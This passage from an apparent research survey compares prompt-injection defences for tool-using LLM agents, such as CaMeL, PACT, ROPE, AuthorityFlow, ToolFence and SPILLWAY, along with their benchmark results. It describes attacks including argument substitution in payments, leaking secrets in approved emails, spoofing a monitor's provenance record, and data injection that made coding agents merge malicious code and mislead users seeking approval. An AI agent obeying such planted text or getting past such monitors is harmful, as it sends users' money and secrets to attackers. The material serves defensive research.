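2. It can ask the quarantined model about the contents and get the answer in a new variable.
3. It can inspect the variable, which makes the conversation untrusted and may rule out later calls.

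The software can also restrict the quarantined model's answer to yes or no. A policy may let the planner act on this answer, even though it comes from untrusted text, because it carries only one bit and is unlikely to contain an instruction.

Costa and colleagues explain the benefits of variables with almost the same example as the one in the separation theorem. In a call to `send_message(recipient, message)`, FIDES can require the call and the recipient to be trusted while allowing the message to depend on a web search. This contradicts Fan and colleagues' description of the design.

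Their description comes closer to the policies that Costa and colleagues tested on AgentDojo. For payments, the policy checked whether the decision to make the call was trusted and ignored the labels on the arguments. In the bill example, the planner would never see the bill, so its decision to pay would count as trusted. FIDES would pay whatever account the quarantined model had extracted, including Mallory's if planted text had misled that model. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could also require trusted arguments. For this bill, that policy would block payment to BillPay as well as to Mallory.

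FIDES can protect a recipient only if the developer writes a policy that protects it. Fan and colleagues' controlled comparison used their own reimplementations of CaMeL and FIDES, so its results apply to whole-call versions of the two systems.

### What an attacker can learn from permitted calls

PACT's theorems concern untrusted values getting into arguments. Dongol studies a separate problem, leaks of private data, using proofs checked in Isabelle, a program that verifies each step.

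Dongol first defines which disclosures count as leaks. He compares the agent with a reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor but never obeys untrusted text. The agent is *relatively secure* if an attacker who can tell any two values of the user's data apart by attacking it could also tell them apart by sending some input to the reference agent. Suppose a user has authorised an assistant to send their calendar to anyone who requests a meeting. An injection that extracts the calendar doesn't count as a leak, because the attacker could have got the calendar by requesting a meeting, but an injection that extracts a password-reset code does.

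Dongol's most general result is that an agent is relatively secure, whatever its plan, if the monitor permanently revokes every tool that an injection could call as soon as the agent first reads untrusted text. The proof assumes that each injection triggers a single call and that the moment when the model obeys doesn't depend on the user's secrets. It also assumes that the attacker can't see refused calls or the timing of messages. In the bill example, however, the agent would lose `send_money` on opening the bill and couldn't pay anyone.

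An approval lets the agent keep access to a tool after reading untrusted text. If a user's approval covers the next email whatever it contains, an injection can use it up first by sending private data, and the monitor then refuses the user's own reply. If the approval covers the exact arguments, only the approved reply can go out. Dongol proves this for every injection that calls the sending tool, provided the model eventually stops following the injection.

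Even exact approval leaks a little information to an attacker who can see when messages arrive. If the private data happens to match the approved reply, the injected call passes the check and the reply arrives one step early, so the attacker learns that the two are the same.

Pinning an argument can't prevent a leak through the decision to make the call. In one of Dongol's examples, the monitor lets the agent fetch a newsletter from only one approved address, which contains no private data. An injection can make the agent's choice of address depend on a secret. The monitor blocks any other address, but the attacker learns something about the secret from whether the newsletter request goes out. A list of permitted values can leak more, because the choice among them can also depend on the secret.

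Tags can miss this kind of leak too. In another example, a CaMeL-style program asks the quarantined model a question and sends the attacker a 1 or a 0, depending on the answer. Both numbers are public constants, so either message passes the tag check, but it reveals something about private notes if the answer depends on them. CaMeL's strict mode is designed to close this gap by also tagging values with the conditions that led to them, but Dongol leaves its analysis to future work. Costa and colleagues accept a similar limit in FIDES. They prove that it can enforce *explicit secrecy*, which covers direct flows of data but not what an attacker infers from the sequence of calls.

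Dongol's definition doesn't measure usefulness, and it excludes harmful actions that leak nothing, such as the payment to Mallory. His closest result to argument substitution involves an injection that makes no call but overwrites a value that the plan later sends. Discarding the injection's changes to memory prevents the resulting leak, but revoking tools doesn't, because the plan's own legitimate call carries the wrong value.

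### Four integrity properties

*Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (Qu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) argues that a secure agent needs four properties and that protecting tool calls provides only some of them.

| Property | Requirement | Example of a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction integrity | Every action results from an instruction by an authenticated user | An agent asked to summarise an email obeys text in it and forwards the user's files |
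| Data flow integrity | Data passed to tools respects limits on where it came from and where it may go | Planted text in a log file adds secret settings to a report for a teammate |
| Judgment integrity | Decisions serve the user's objectives and resist manipulation by untrusted data | A paper's praise of itself leads a reviewing agent to rate it too highly |
| Tool integrity | Every software component does only what it declares | An image-generation add-on also steals the user's SSH key, which gives access to other computers |

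The payment to Mallory violates data flow integrity because the account number came from a source that had no authority to set the payee. If the user told the agent to follow a particular document, instruction integrity permits actions within the scope of that document.

Qu and colleagues argue that the four properties are jointly sufficient. They treat each step an agent takes as reasoning about data, constructing a call or running a component, and they match every way of corrupting these operations to one of the properties. This is an informal case analysis, so it holds only if the list of cases is complete.

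They define judgment integrity with a formula:

*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ *δ*) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

Here *q* is the user's request, *d* is the untrusted data the agent must read, and *J* is the agent's decision. *δ* is an addition to the data that doesn't change the correct answer, and ⊕ means inserting it. The equation must hold for every such addition. If *d* is a submitted paper and *δ* is a sentence claiming that leading experts admire it, the agent must give the paper the same score with or without the sentence.

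A check on tool calls can't prevent instructions injected into a paper from changing the score that a reviewing agent gives it. Suppose the agent calls `submit_review(paper, score)`. A monitor can confirm that the agent is reviewing the right paper and that the score is between 1 and 10, but an honest 4 and a manipulated 9 both pass. Tracking provenance doesn't help because both scores depend on the paper. A rule that rejected scores influenced by the paper would reject every genuine review. Like the flat monitor in the separation theorem, this monitor can't distinguish the acceptable call from the harmful one, because they look the same in every respect that it checks.

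The paper can't be kept out of the reasoning either, because it is the evidence. Pinning can limit the damage in some tasks. For example, it can restrict a shopping agent to approved sellers, but the agent could still be persuaded to choose the worst of them.

The formula is hard to apply because deciding whether an addition is irrelevant requires knowing what a correct reviewer would conclude. Taken literally, it also requires the agent to give the same answer every time it reads the same paper, which models often don't do. Qu and colleagues present the four properties as an ideal for designers and acknowledge that judgment integrity is the least developed.

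They give CaMeL full ratings for instruction and data flow integrity, but credit it with neither judgment nor tool integrity. They reserve full ratings for properties that a system provably enforces, so CaMeL's look generous given that Dongol describes its security as "argued by design rather than proved".

### What the proofs assume

PACT's theorems assume that the contracts assign the right roles. This isn't always easy, because an argument called `query` may be harmless content for a search engine but a command for a database. PACT's automatic method assigned 87.1% of roles correctly on 20 real tools. Systematic errors matter more than scattered ones. If a contract labels recipients as content, PACT will accept a recipient from a web page even though its tests are working as designed.

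The theorems also assume correct provenance, but a language model's output doesn't come with a record of its sources. PACT compares each value with earlier inputs and tool results, looks for recognisable transformations, and asks another language model about some of the remaining cases. The method was right 77.4% of the time on the same tools. Fan and colleagues think the most important remaining error is trusting a tool's output too much, because no later test corrects it.

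Other monitors have similar trouble. The one in *The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) recognises derived values that a developer has registered in advance, but it can't follow arbitrary paraphrases. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack on the provenance record itself. The monitor accepts a payee that has already appeared in a structured field, so an attacker can plant text that it treats as a directory entry. The attack gets past the monitor without misleading the model. Accepting only values from tool results doesn't prevent this, because the planted entry arrives in a tool result. The proposed remedy is to accept a value only if it comes from the response to a lookup that the agent actually made.

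The runtime must also be trustworthy, so an attacker must not be able to alter the monitor or its contracts. Dongol's proofs require every read of untrusted text, not just every call, to pass through the monitor, so they don't apply to an agent with an unmonitored browser. They also require a new session to clear everything the model retains from such text, and an agent that carries memories between sessions can violate this requirement.

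Fan and colleagues exclude two kinds of attack from their guarantee, even when all their assumptions hold. The first is harmful text in a permitted content field, such as false payment details in an email that the agent sends to the right colleague. The second is a dangerous call made entirely with trusted values. PACT allows this call because its contracts don't record whether the user's task needs the tool.

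## Experiments in which an injection changes an argument

The proofs for PACT and ROPE assume correct rules and correct records of where each value came from. A working agent has to produce both itself, often with help from a language model. Experiments can measure how often a wrong value still gets past the checks and how many ordinary tasks the checks block.

### FactAuthBench

Wang and colleagues built the benchmark FactAuthBench to test parameter poisoning, their term for argument substitution. The benchmark extends AgentDojo's four applications and has 144 cases. The agent attempts each task once with no planted text and once after an outsider has put false information somewhere they can write to, such as an email, a review or a transaction note. The outsider can't alter the user's request, the tools or protected records. An attack succeeds if the outsider's value appears in a tool call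 that runs.

These are some of the results for two agent models, Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and OpenAI's older GPT-4o:

| Defence | Benign utility, Qwen | Attack success, Qwen | Benign utility, GPT-4o | Attack success, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.28% | 93.06% | 81.94% | 57.64% |
| MELON | 86.81% | 79.17% | 79.17% | 43.06% |
| Spotlighting | 92.36% | 69.44% | 84.72% | 59.72% |
| IPIGuard | 70.83% | 47.92% | 81.94% | 67.36% |
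| DRIFT | 86.11% | 39.58% | 79.86% | 37.50% |
| AuthorityFlow | 82.64% | 9.03% | 73.61% | 5.56% |
| CaMeL | 43.75% | 0.69% | 39.58% | 2.08% |

MELON runs the agent again with the user's request masked and flags any call that recurs, since planted text probably caused it. This works poorly in these experiments, most likely because the user did ask for the call and only one value in it is wrong. Spotlighting marks untrusted text so that the model can recognise it, and IPIGuard plans in advance which tools the task needs. With GPT-4o, more attacks succeeded under either Spotlighting or IPIGuard than with no defence. DRIFT does better, and it also derives constraints on arguments from the request.

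With Qwen, CaMeL let through one of 144 attacks but completed fewer than half of the ordinary tasks. AuthorityFlow, which Wang and colleagues designed, let through 13 attacks and completed 119 ordinary tasks, compared with 130 when there was no defence.

A defence can stop an attack and still leave the user's task unfinished. The undefended Qwen agent completed 3.47% of tasks under attack, because the attack takes over the call that the task needs. AuthorityFlow raised this to 27.08%, but with GPT-4o it lowered completion from 27.78% to 20.83%. Wang and colleagues then added a step called purification, which uses the failed check to propose a corrected value and checks that value too. Completion under attack rose to 58.33% with Qwen and 60.42% with GPT-4o, and attack success stayed the same.

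### How AuthorityFlow checks a value

AuthorityFlow applies the relation *A*(*r*, *f*), which says whether source *r* may determine fact *f* for the user's task. It has three stages:

1. **Deciding who may determine what.** AuthorityFlow splits tool output into spans, each with a single origin and a single answer to who can edit it. It rates each span's general authority as high, low or unknown. It then uses the request and the tool descriptions to work out which facts each span may determine. It freezes this relation, written *Â*, before it looks at any proposed value, so later text can't change it.
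2. **Tracing the value.** For each argument, AuthorityFlow lists the facts that the value depends on, including intermediate ones, and finds the evidence for each.
3. **Checking the evidence.** The evidence must support the fact, and every span it comes from must have the authority to determine that fact.

The third stage accepts a fact *f* with evidence *E* only if

*V*(*f*) = *S*(*E*, *f*) ∧ ⋀<sub>*r* ∈ *R*(*E*)</sub> *Â*(*r*, *f*)

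is true. *S* is 1 if the evidence supports the fact, and *R*(*E*) is the set of spans that the evidence comes from. Every fact behind an argument has to pass, and so does every important argument in the call.

In the bill example, a stray message might contain the claim that BillPay's account number has changed to Mallory's. The message supports that claim, so *S* is 1. But the user never authorized the message as a source for the payee, so *Â* is 0 and the payment fails the check.

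Wang and colleagues tested what each part contributes by removing one at a time, with Qwen as the agent:

| Version | Benign utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 82.64% | 9.03% |
| No check of source authority | 86.81% | 62.50% |
| No check that the evidence supports the fact | 84.03% | 28.47% |
| Authority fixed for each source, whatever the task | 59.72% | 7.64% |
| No tracing through intermediate facts | 56.94% | 11.81% |

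When AuthorityFlow does not check source authority, attack success rises to 62.50%. It still checks whether some text supports the value, but the attacker has supplied such text. Fixing each source's authority in advance is about as secure as the complete version but lowers benign utility by 23 percentage points. This is good evidence that the right source for a fact depends on the task, and that a permanent list of trusted sources would block a lot of legitimate work.

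The weak point is that the verifier is a language model and has to read the attacker's text to decide what that text supports. With Qwen as both agent and verifier, attack success was 9.03%. It rose to 15.28% with GPT-4o as the verifier and to 24.31% with Llama-3.3-70B, which also cut benign utility to 62.50%. Wang and colleagues suggest that a mismatch between the agent and the verifier may be partly responsible. They also say that the verifier's robustness to complex adversarial reasoning needs more work.

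### PACT with perfect and automatic labels

Fan and colleagues first tested PACT on 17 small scenarios, giving it perfect information about where every value came from. We can infer from the error counts that nine scenarios were legitimate calls and eight were attacks. PACT judged all 17 correctly. Their whole-call version of FIDES blocked three legitimate calls and allowed five attacks. Their whole-call version of CaMeL stopped every attack but blocked six legitimate calls.

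PACT's perfect score isn't very surprising, because the contract gives the right answer almost by definition if the roles and origins are right. The tests in which Fan and colleagues removed parts of PACT are more informative. Without roles for the arguments, utility fell from 100% to 40%. Without the memory of earlier origins, security fell from 100% to 80%, because text from a web page looked more trustworthy after passing through a second tool.

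They also measured how more detailed contracts affect security and utility. Security was 100% at every level of detail. Utility was 8.3% at L0, which requires every argument to be trusted, and 58.3% at L1, which has one threshold for the whole call. It reached 100% at L2, where each role has its own requirement.

The tests on AgentDojo are more realistic because software drafted the 74 contracts and inferred where values came from. In the results below, utility is the share of the 97 ordinary tasks completed, and security is the share of the 27 attacker goals that failed.

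| Model | Utility, no defence | Utility, CaMeL | Utility, PACT | Security, no defence | Security, PACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-turbo | 20.6% | 11.3% | 18.6% | 92.6% | 100% |
| Qwen-plus | 60.8% | 29.9% | 45.4% | 88.9% | 100% |
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% | 96.3% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% | 96.3% | 100% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% | 88.9% | 100% |

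Fan and colleagues report 100% security for PACT on both Qwen-turbo and Qwen-plus in their results table, but 96.3% in their text. With 27 goals, the difference is one attack.

A bigger problem is that only one to three attacks succeeded against each undefended model, so PACT had at most three to stop per model. With PACT, the agents completed between 2 and 15 fewer of the 97 tasks, depending on the model. These results are therefore better evidence of PACT's utility advantage over CaMeL than of its ability to stop argument substitution.

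PACT loses some utility because its automatic labelling gets some roles and origins wrong. Fan and colleagues deliberately introduced wrong roles to test their effect. With half the roles randomly mislabelled, security was still 88% and utility was 72%. When they labelled every target as content, security fell to 40% because PACT then let outside text choose recipients. Labelling all content as targets kept security at 100% but reduced utility to 40%.

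In a week-long trial with 280 calls across 15 tools, PACT blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 legitimate calls. Setting up the contracts took 75 minutes. The trial was small, but it suggests that false alarms can be rare in routine work.

### ToolFence and the 85 within-tool attacks

With Qwen3-max as the agent, ToolFence reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 21.2% to 0%. The share of tasks completed fell from 66.3% to 64.3% without an attack and rose from 55.2% to 62.1% under attack. Li and colleagues report that no attack succeeded with the other three models either.

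Other defences did about as well on the same cases. CaMeL had an attack success rate of 0% with all four models, and so did AttriGuard, which replays calls with less influence from outside text. PromptArmor uses a language model to delete suspicious text before the agent reads it and doesn't check arguments, but its rate was 0.8% with Qwen3-max.

It therefore helps that Li and colleagues separate AgentDojo's attacks into cross-tool and within-tool cases. Of the 85 within-tool cases, 42 involve banking, 19 Slack, 18 the office workspace and 6 the travel agency. Li and colleagues give the separate results only as a chart, but they describe ToolFence's attack success rate as near zero for both kinds. A defence that only limits the agent to relevant tools stopped many cross-tool attacks but was noticeably weaker against within-tool ones, as one would expect.

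The clearest numbers on ToolFence's argument checks come from Agent Security Bench (ASB), another collection of simulated tasks. Li and colleagues used a mixture of planted tool results and poisoned memory, with Llama-3.3-70B as the agent:

| Version | Tasks completed under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 40.1% | 45.4% |
| Complete ToolFence | 44.3% | 5.1% |
| No argument bindings | 45.0% | 24.0% |
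| No granting of missing capabilities | 35.8% | 4.8% |
| A model judges every call | 42.0% | 7.0% |

Removing the argument bindings made attacks succeed almost five times as often and barely helped the agent complete tasks. Removing the judge that grants missing capabilities hardly changed security, but task completion fell below the undefended level because the initial plan often left out a legitimate step. In this test, most of the potential loss in task completion therefore came from fixing the agent's permitted steps too early rather than from checking arguments.

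In another experiment, checking the source of values stopped 23 of 285 unauthorised proposals, while checking the stage of the task and checking the limit on uses stopped 113 each. These proportions partly reflect the mix that Li and colleagues chose, because they had added proposals made at the wrong stage and repeats of spent permissions. The experiment shows that the checks catch different things, but not that bindings matter less or how often each kind of attack would occur in practice.

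### Why strict origin checks block ordinary tasks

ROPE has the most detailed evidence on lost utility. Ma and colleagues tested it mainly on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 tasks involving code repositories, shopping and daily life, in which the agent often has to change its plan because of something it reads. Across four models and 560 attack cases per model, attacks succeeded 0.2–0.3% of the time with ROPE and 37.4–61.8% of the time without a defence. ROPE reduced benign utility from 46.7% to 36.7% with GPT-4o-mini, and from 65.0% to 45.0% with Qwen3-235B.

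To see how much the rules should depend on the request, they replaced ROPE's router with fixed policies. These are the results with GPT-4o-mini:

| Where sensitive values may come from | Benign utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Only the request | 18.3% | 0.0% |
| The default rules, unchanged for the task | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| Anything in the environment | 35.0% | 30.6% |
| The router's rules for the task | 36.7% | 0.3% |

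The router therefore keeps almost all the security of the strictest policy while completing twice as many tasks. Like AuthorityFlow's task-specific authority, it helps because requests differ in which details they leave unspecified. A rule that suits "send $50 to this account" will block "pay Anna at the account she sends me", which doesn't specify the account.

This result depends on a good router. Ma and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 as the router, a much stronger model than the agents. With Gemini-3-Flash instead, attack success rose to 5.8%, because Gemini relaxed 67 of the default rules across the 60 tasks, whereas Opus relaxed 2. Forbidding the router to relax any rule brought attack success to 0% with every router they tested, but the agents then completed only 15.0–18.3% of tasks with the three cheaper routers.

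Ma and colleagues also examined what went wrong when there was no attack. Across AgentDyn and three of AgentDojo's applications, 215 of 411 attempts failed, but ROPE had blocked a call in only 96 of them. Of the other 119, 100 failed without a defence too. The 96 failures in which ROPE blocked something had three causes:

- **No trusted source (83 cases).** The value the agent needed appeared only in content that an outsider could have written, as with the payee on the electricity bill.
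- **Different wording (10 cases).** For example, the agent gave a calendar event a slightly different title from the one ROPE expected.
- **An unnecessarily strict rule (3 cases).** The router didn't let the agent take a username from an email.

Better engineering could probably fix the last two causes. The first is a consequence of ROPE's guarantee, since a real account number and a false one can have the same origin. The remedy is to give the real value a better origin, such as a signed bill or a payee record that outsiders can't edit.

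This may also explain why AuthorityFlow loses less utility than ROPE. In Wang and colleagues' main example, a protected payee record holds the right account number, and the attacker's number appears elsewhere. A check can therefore reject the false number, and the agent can still complete the task. Many of the tasks ROPE blocked had no such record.

On AgentDojo, attacks against ROPE succeeded more often, at a rate of 3.7–4.6%. None of the successful attacks caused harm through an argument whose origin ROPE restricts. Of the 51 successes across both benchmarks, 44 worked through the agent's reply or the text of a message it was allowed to send. In the other seven, the user had let content that anyone could write determine a sensitive value, and ROPE had not restricted that value.

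### CaMeL's different results, and the cost in time

CaMeL appears in all of these comparisons, with very different results. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, a study of simple filters and weak benchmarks, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) couldn't completely reproduce CaMeL's results and quoted the published ones.

| Study | Benchmark | Model | CaMeL's benign utility | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
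| Bhagwatkar and colleagues, quoting published results | AgentDojo | GPT-4o | 53.60% | 0% |
| Wang and colleagues | FactAuthBench | GPT-4o | 39.58% | 2.08% |
| Li and colleagues | AgentDojo | Qwen3-max | 43.1% | 0% |
| Fan and colleagues | AgentDojo | GPT-4o-mini | 30.9% | 0% |
| Ma and colleagues | AgentDyn | GPT-4o | 0% | 0% |

The choice of model explains part of this. CaMeL needs a model that can turn a request into a working program, which is harder than choosing one tool at a time. In Li and colleagues' tests alone, CaMeL's benign utility on AgentDojo ranged from 32.1% with Gemma-3-27B to 48.4% with GPT-4.1-mini. They used the same model for planning and for reading untrusted text, so CaMeL never had a stronger model for planning.

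The results depend even more on the tasks. CaMeL writes its program before reading any untrusted text, but AgentDyn's tasks often depend on what the agent finds along the way. CaMeL completed none of these tasks with any of the four models, so its 0% attack success rate there can't be used to judge its security.

Implementations and policies differ too. Wang and colleagues ran CaMeL with its security policies switched on, and these can block legitimate calls as well as attacks. Li and colleagues adapted the official code to their own testing setup. CaMeL's utility in one paper is therefore not directly comparable with another defence's utility in a different paper.

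The same is true of speed. On 200 AgentDojo cases with Qwen3-max, Li and colleagues measured these average times per case:

| Defence | Time | Compared with no defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.31 s | 1× |
| PromptArmor | 9.5 s | 1.51× |
| ToolFence | 10.3 s | 1.63× |
| CaMeL | 81.7 s | 12.95× |

CaMeL is slow because it may call a model several times to write the program, repair errors and read untrusted text. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that it took 2.5 times as long as their own filter on attacks in AgentDojo's bank and Slack suites. Li and colleagues reported a larger ratio, but they compared CaMeL with an undefended agent. CaMeL also used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an undefended agent.

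Comparing a value with a rule takes hardly any time. At least 99% of PACT's checks took less than 272 microseconds. The delays come from the language models that write rules, infer where values came from or review unusual tool calls. ToolFence reduces these delays by reusing earlier approvals. On ASB, it consulted its judge 0.9 times per task, compared with 2.8 for a system that had a model judge every tool call.

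### How weak benchmarks flatter defences

Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a defence called the Sanitizer, in which a language model reads each tool result alongside the user's request and removes anything that looks like an injection. The Sanitizer doesn't record where values came from or restrict any argument. With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, it still reduced attack success from 57.69% to 0%, while benign utility fell from 83.02% to 74.09%.

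A score of 0% on AgentDojo isn't good evidence that a defence's argument checks work, because a defence without such checks can get the same score. Bhagwatkar and colleagues then tried stronger attacks on AgentDojo's Slack tasks, including some that adapted to the defence. Attack success rose from 0% to 30% against the Sanitizer and from 8% to 75.5% against PromptArmor.

They also found errors in the benchmarks themselves:

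- **AgentDojo** sometimes overwrites information that the task needs, such as the amounts on a bill. An agent that ignores the planted text still can't pay the bill correctly. One of its checks also fails the agent if the right person receives two messages instead of one. After they fixed such problems, an undefended GPT-4o agent's completion rate under attack rose from 60.87% to 72.19%.
- **ASB** adds the attacker's tools to the agent's selection even when the agent hadn't chosen them, and counts any use of them as a successful attack. When Bhagwatkar and colleagues let the agent choose its own tools, attack success fell from 73.58% to 9.25%. An agent can also get full marks for utility by calling every ordinary tool, whether or not the calls make sense.
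- **InjecAgent**, a set of simulated tool calls, doesn't measure utility. PACT blocked all 1,598 attack calls in it, but a program that blocked everything would have done so too.

The ASB problem could affect ToolFence's results when it runs without argument bindings. Li and colleagues adapted ASB to their own test environment, so it isn't clear how much of the problem remained. The comparison between versions of ToolFence is probably more reliable than the absolute rates, since every version ran on the same cases.

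Scoring errors can also make a defence look worse than it is. Ma and colleagues found three checks that could count a blocked attack as a success. One counted an attempt to invite someone to Slack and then remove them, even if the defence had refused the invitation. Another looked for a file in a certain place without checking that it was the attacker's. Ma and colleagues corrected all three checks for every defence they compared.

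### What a fixed set of attacks can't show

Even a perfect benchmark contains a limited number of attacks, so a defence could stop all of them and still let others through. If the 85 within-tool cases were a random sample of all possible ones, a defence that lets through 3.5% of attacks would have about a one-in-twenty chance of stopping all 85. With the 27 goals in PACT's tests, the same is true of a defence that lets through about 10%. Real attackers also don't choose at random, since they can look for the cases that work and repeat them.

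Testing more phrasings of the planted text is useful for defences in which a model reads that text, such as AuthorityFlow's verifier or the Sanitizer, because rewording can fool the model. Rewording can't change ROPE's decision about a particular account number, because ROPE doesn't interpret the text. A harder test for ROPE would put the false number where ROPE's labels are wrong, or in a record that it wrongly treats as trusted. FactAuthBench can't test the second case, because its attacker isn't allowed to alter protected records.

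ToolFence's rule accepts a payee that appears in the bill the user named, and some of AgentDojo's planted text is inside a bill. The 0% attack success rate may therefore be partly due to ToolFence's other checks, or to the particular payments the attacks requested. Li and colleagues don't separate these explanations. A better test would change only the account number on the bill and leave the amount and number of payments as the user expects.

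The agents in these studies also ran on older or smaller models, such as GPT-4o, Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini-2.5-Flash. A newer model might ignore more of the planted text or be better at finding and using the false value, so we can't infer from the undefended rates how often argument substitution would work against the best current agents.

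## Experiments in which the pinned arguments stay correct

A defence did well in those experiments if it kept the attacker's value out of a restricted argument, but some attacks don't need to change a restricted argument. An agent can email the right colleague and include a password, or merge the right code change without having reviewed it. Both calls would pass a check that only compares recipients and identifiers with their pins.

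### Secrets and false statements in an approved message

Qu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to debug an application and email a report to a teammate. Text planted in a log file gets the agent to include in the report the contents of `.env`, where developers often keep passwords and access keys. The user chose the recipient and wanted the agent to write the report, so ToolFence would let the email through if its plan treated the body as a free argument. PACT would also let it through, because it accepts text from any source as message content.

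The harm depends on the teammate, who may already have the keys or may paste the report into a ticket that outsiders can read. This case is an illustration rather than an experiment, and the obvious response is to check the destination and clean the content separately.

Lim, Chang and Lee (2026), in *SPILLWAY*, built a defence along these lines. It relies on the fact that tools usually return data in named fields, with an email's sender in one field and its body in another. SPILLWAY collects addresses and account numbers from the fields meant for them before the software turns the result into text for the model. Let *X* be the target values in a proposed call that appear in tool output but not in the user's request. The basic lookup allows the call if

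*X* ⊆ *I* and *X* ∩ *F* = ∅

where *I* is the collection of identities and *F* is the set of values that appear in free text, such as email bodies. A few fixed rules cover targets that the user named indirectly. None of this involves a model.

Before the agent reads the text, a program called the sanitizer deletes passages that match its rules for planted instructions. If the lookup refuses a call, a separate model may restore it unless the target was in a deleted passage.

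Lim and colleagues ran AgentDojo's standard attack on three agent models, for a total of 2,847 cases. Without a defence, the attacker redirected an action in 30.5% of cases on average. With SPILLWAY this never happened, and benign utility fell only from 54.0% to 52.2%.

But their guarantee covers only where an action goes. They state that no target check covers injected content sent to a legitimate target, which is what happens in the debugging report. Their main measure also leaves out attacks that only get the agent to repeat the attacker's text. In the travel application, the published rates work out to 23 successful attacks of this kind in 420 cases with no defence. The number was also 23 with ROPE, which checks where sensitive values came from and stopped every redirected action in that application.

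No attacks of this kind succeeded against SPILLWAY, so its sanitizer did help. However, one of the sanitizer's rules looks for the markers that AgentDojo's standard attack puts around its planted text, so this is a weak test of how it would handle unfamiliar wording. Lim and colleagues also tried attacks that other researchers had optimised by computer. Across 144 banking cases that they hadn't used when writing the rules, two attacks succeeded. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning succeeded in 0.6% of cases on average. These figures again count redirected actions, so they don't measure how often a secret would leave in an approved email.

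If an attacker controls only free text, no rewording can make SPILLWAY's lookup accept a target that appears in that text but not in the request. Rewording can, however, produce a passage that the rules in its sanitizer don't match.

Even the lookup's assumption can fail, since anyone who emails the user fills in the sender field. Lim and colleagues tested this in 126 cases in which the planted emails came from the attacker's own address. No attack succeeded against SPILLWAY, but only one had worked on the undefended agent, so the test provides little evidence of how well SPILLWAY stops such attacks.

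*The Framing Gap* (2026), a paper on how agents leak data, also gives reasons to doubt checks that read content. A model told not to disclose secrets may still follow a planted request that looks like part of its task, and a filter on outgoing text can miss a secret that the attacker has disguised. The paper favours restricting destinations and keeping secrets away from the component that an injection can influence, neither of which depends on the wording. Restricting destinations doesn't help in the debugging case, because the teammate is an approved destination. Blocking access to `.env` does help, because the agent can't copy from a file it can't open, but the agent sometimes needs those settings to find the bug.

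A compromise is to let the agent read the secret but limit who may receive anything derived from it, as FIDES does with its lists of permitted readers. *APPA* (2026) applies the same idea and includes a test in which a user asks the agent to send two emails, one telling the finance lead the status of an invoice and one giving the whole company a routine update. The invoice's reference number conceals a confidential token. The test checks whether the system can keep the token from people who shouldn't have it and still send the routine update.

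In the debugging case, a rule that only the user may read `.env` would block the report even though its recipient is correct. The rule would probably also block some legitimate reports, because once the agent has read the file, the software may be unable to determine which sentences depend on it.

Limiting who can read a message doesn't stop it from containing false statements. If planted text leads the agent to put Mallory's account number in an email to a colleague who pays the bills, the email contains nothing secret and the colleague is allowed to read it. *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) partly addresses this by treating copied text as untrusted again whenever it reaches another agent or tool that can act. An agent that received the email would then need another source for the account number. This doesn't protect a human colleague, though an email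 that showed where the number came from would give them a reason to check it.

### Text that passes for trusted data

Some pins depend on knowing who wrote something. "Pay Anna at the account she sends me" is safe only if the system can tell Anna's messages from a stranger's. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that pass off a stranger's text to the model as information about who wrote something.

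They divide what an agent reads into trusted data *D*<sub>T</sub>, which the tool generates itself, and untrusted data *D*<sub>U</sub>, which outsiders can write. An email's sender field belongs to the first group and its body to the second. *I* now stands for the instructions, *D*<sub>A</sub> for the attacker's text, and ‖ for adding one text to another. In an ordinary instruction injection, the model behaves as if the attacker's text were part of its instructions:

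LLM(*I*, (*D*<sub>T</sub>, *D*<sub>U</sub> ‖ *D*<sub>A</sub>)) ≈ LLM(*I* ‖ *D*<sub>A</sub>, (*D*<sub>T</sub>, *D*<sub>U</sub>))

In *agent data injection*, it behaves as if that text were part of the trusted data:

LLM(*I*, (*D*<sub>T</sub>, *D*<sub>U</sub> ‖ *D*<sub>A</sub>)) ≈ LLM(*I*, (*D*<sub>T</sub> ‖ *D*<sub>A</sub>, *D*<sub>U</sub>))

The agent continues the user's task but is wrong about who wrote something, which item an identifier refers to, or what it has already done.

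Choi and colleagues first tested models without any tools. They asked the models questions about emails, calendars, code comments and web pages, such as who wrote the first comment, and counted an attack as successful when the model answered with the attacker's data.

| Model | Success on structured records | Success on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 40.3% | 100% |
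| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

They also demonstrated the attack on six products. Three web agents (Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser) clicked on something the attacker had chosen. Three coding agents (Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI) mistook a stranger's comment for a project maintainer's and proposed running a command from it. In another demonstration, the coding agents merged a malicious code change without looking at the code. These demonstrations show that the attack is possible but not how often it would work. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports, and Nanobrowser had not replied when the paper came out.

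By default, the coding agents ask the user for approval before running a command. In the demonstrations, the agent repeated its mistaken belief when explaining why the command was needed, so a user who relied on the explanation would have approved the attack.

The clearest comparison with instruction injection comes from AgentDojo, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Only 2 of 935 instruction injections succeeded without an added defence, compared with 53 of 108 data injections. Training has evidently made this model good at ignoring planted orders, but that doesn't help when the planted text isn't an order. Added defences gave these results:

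| Defence | What it does | Data injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 49.1% |
| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | looks for planted instructions in what the agent reads | 50.0% |
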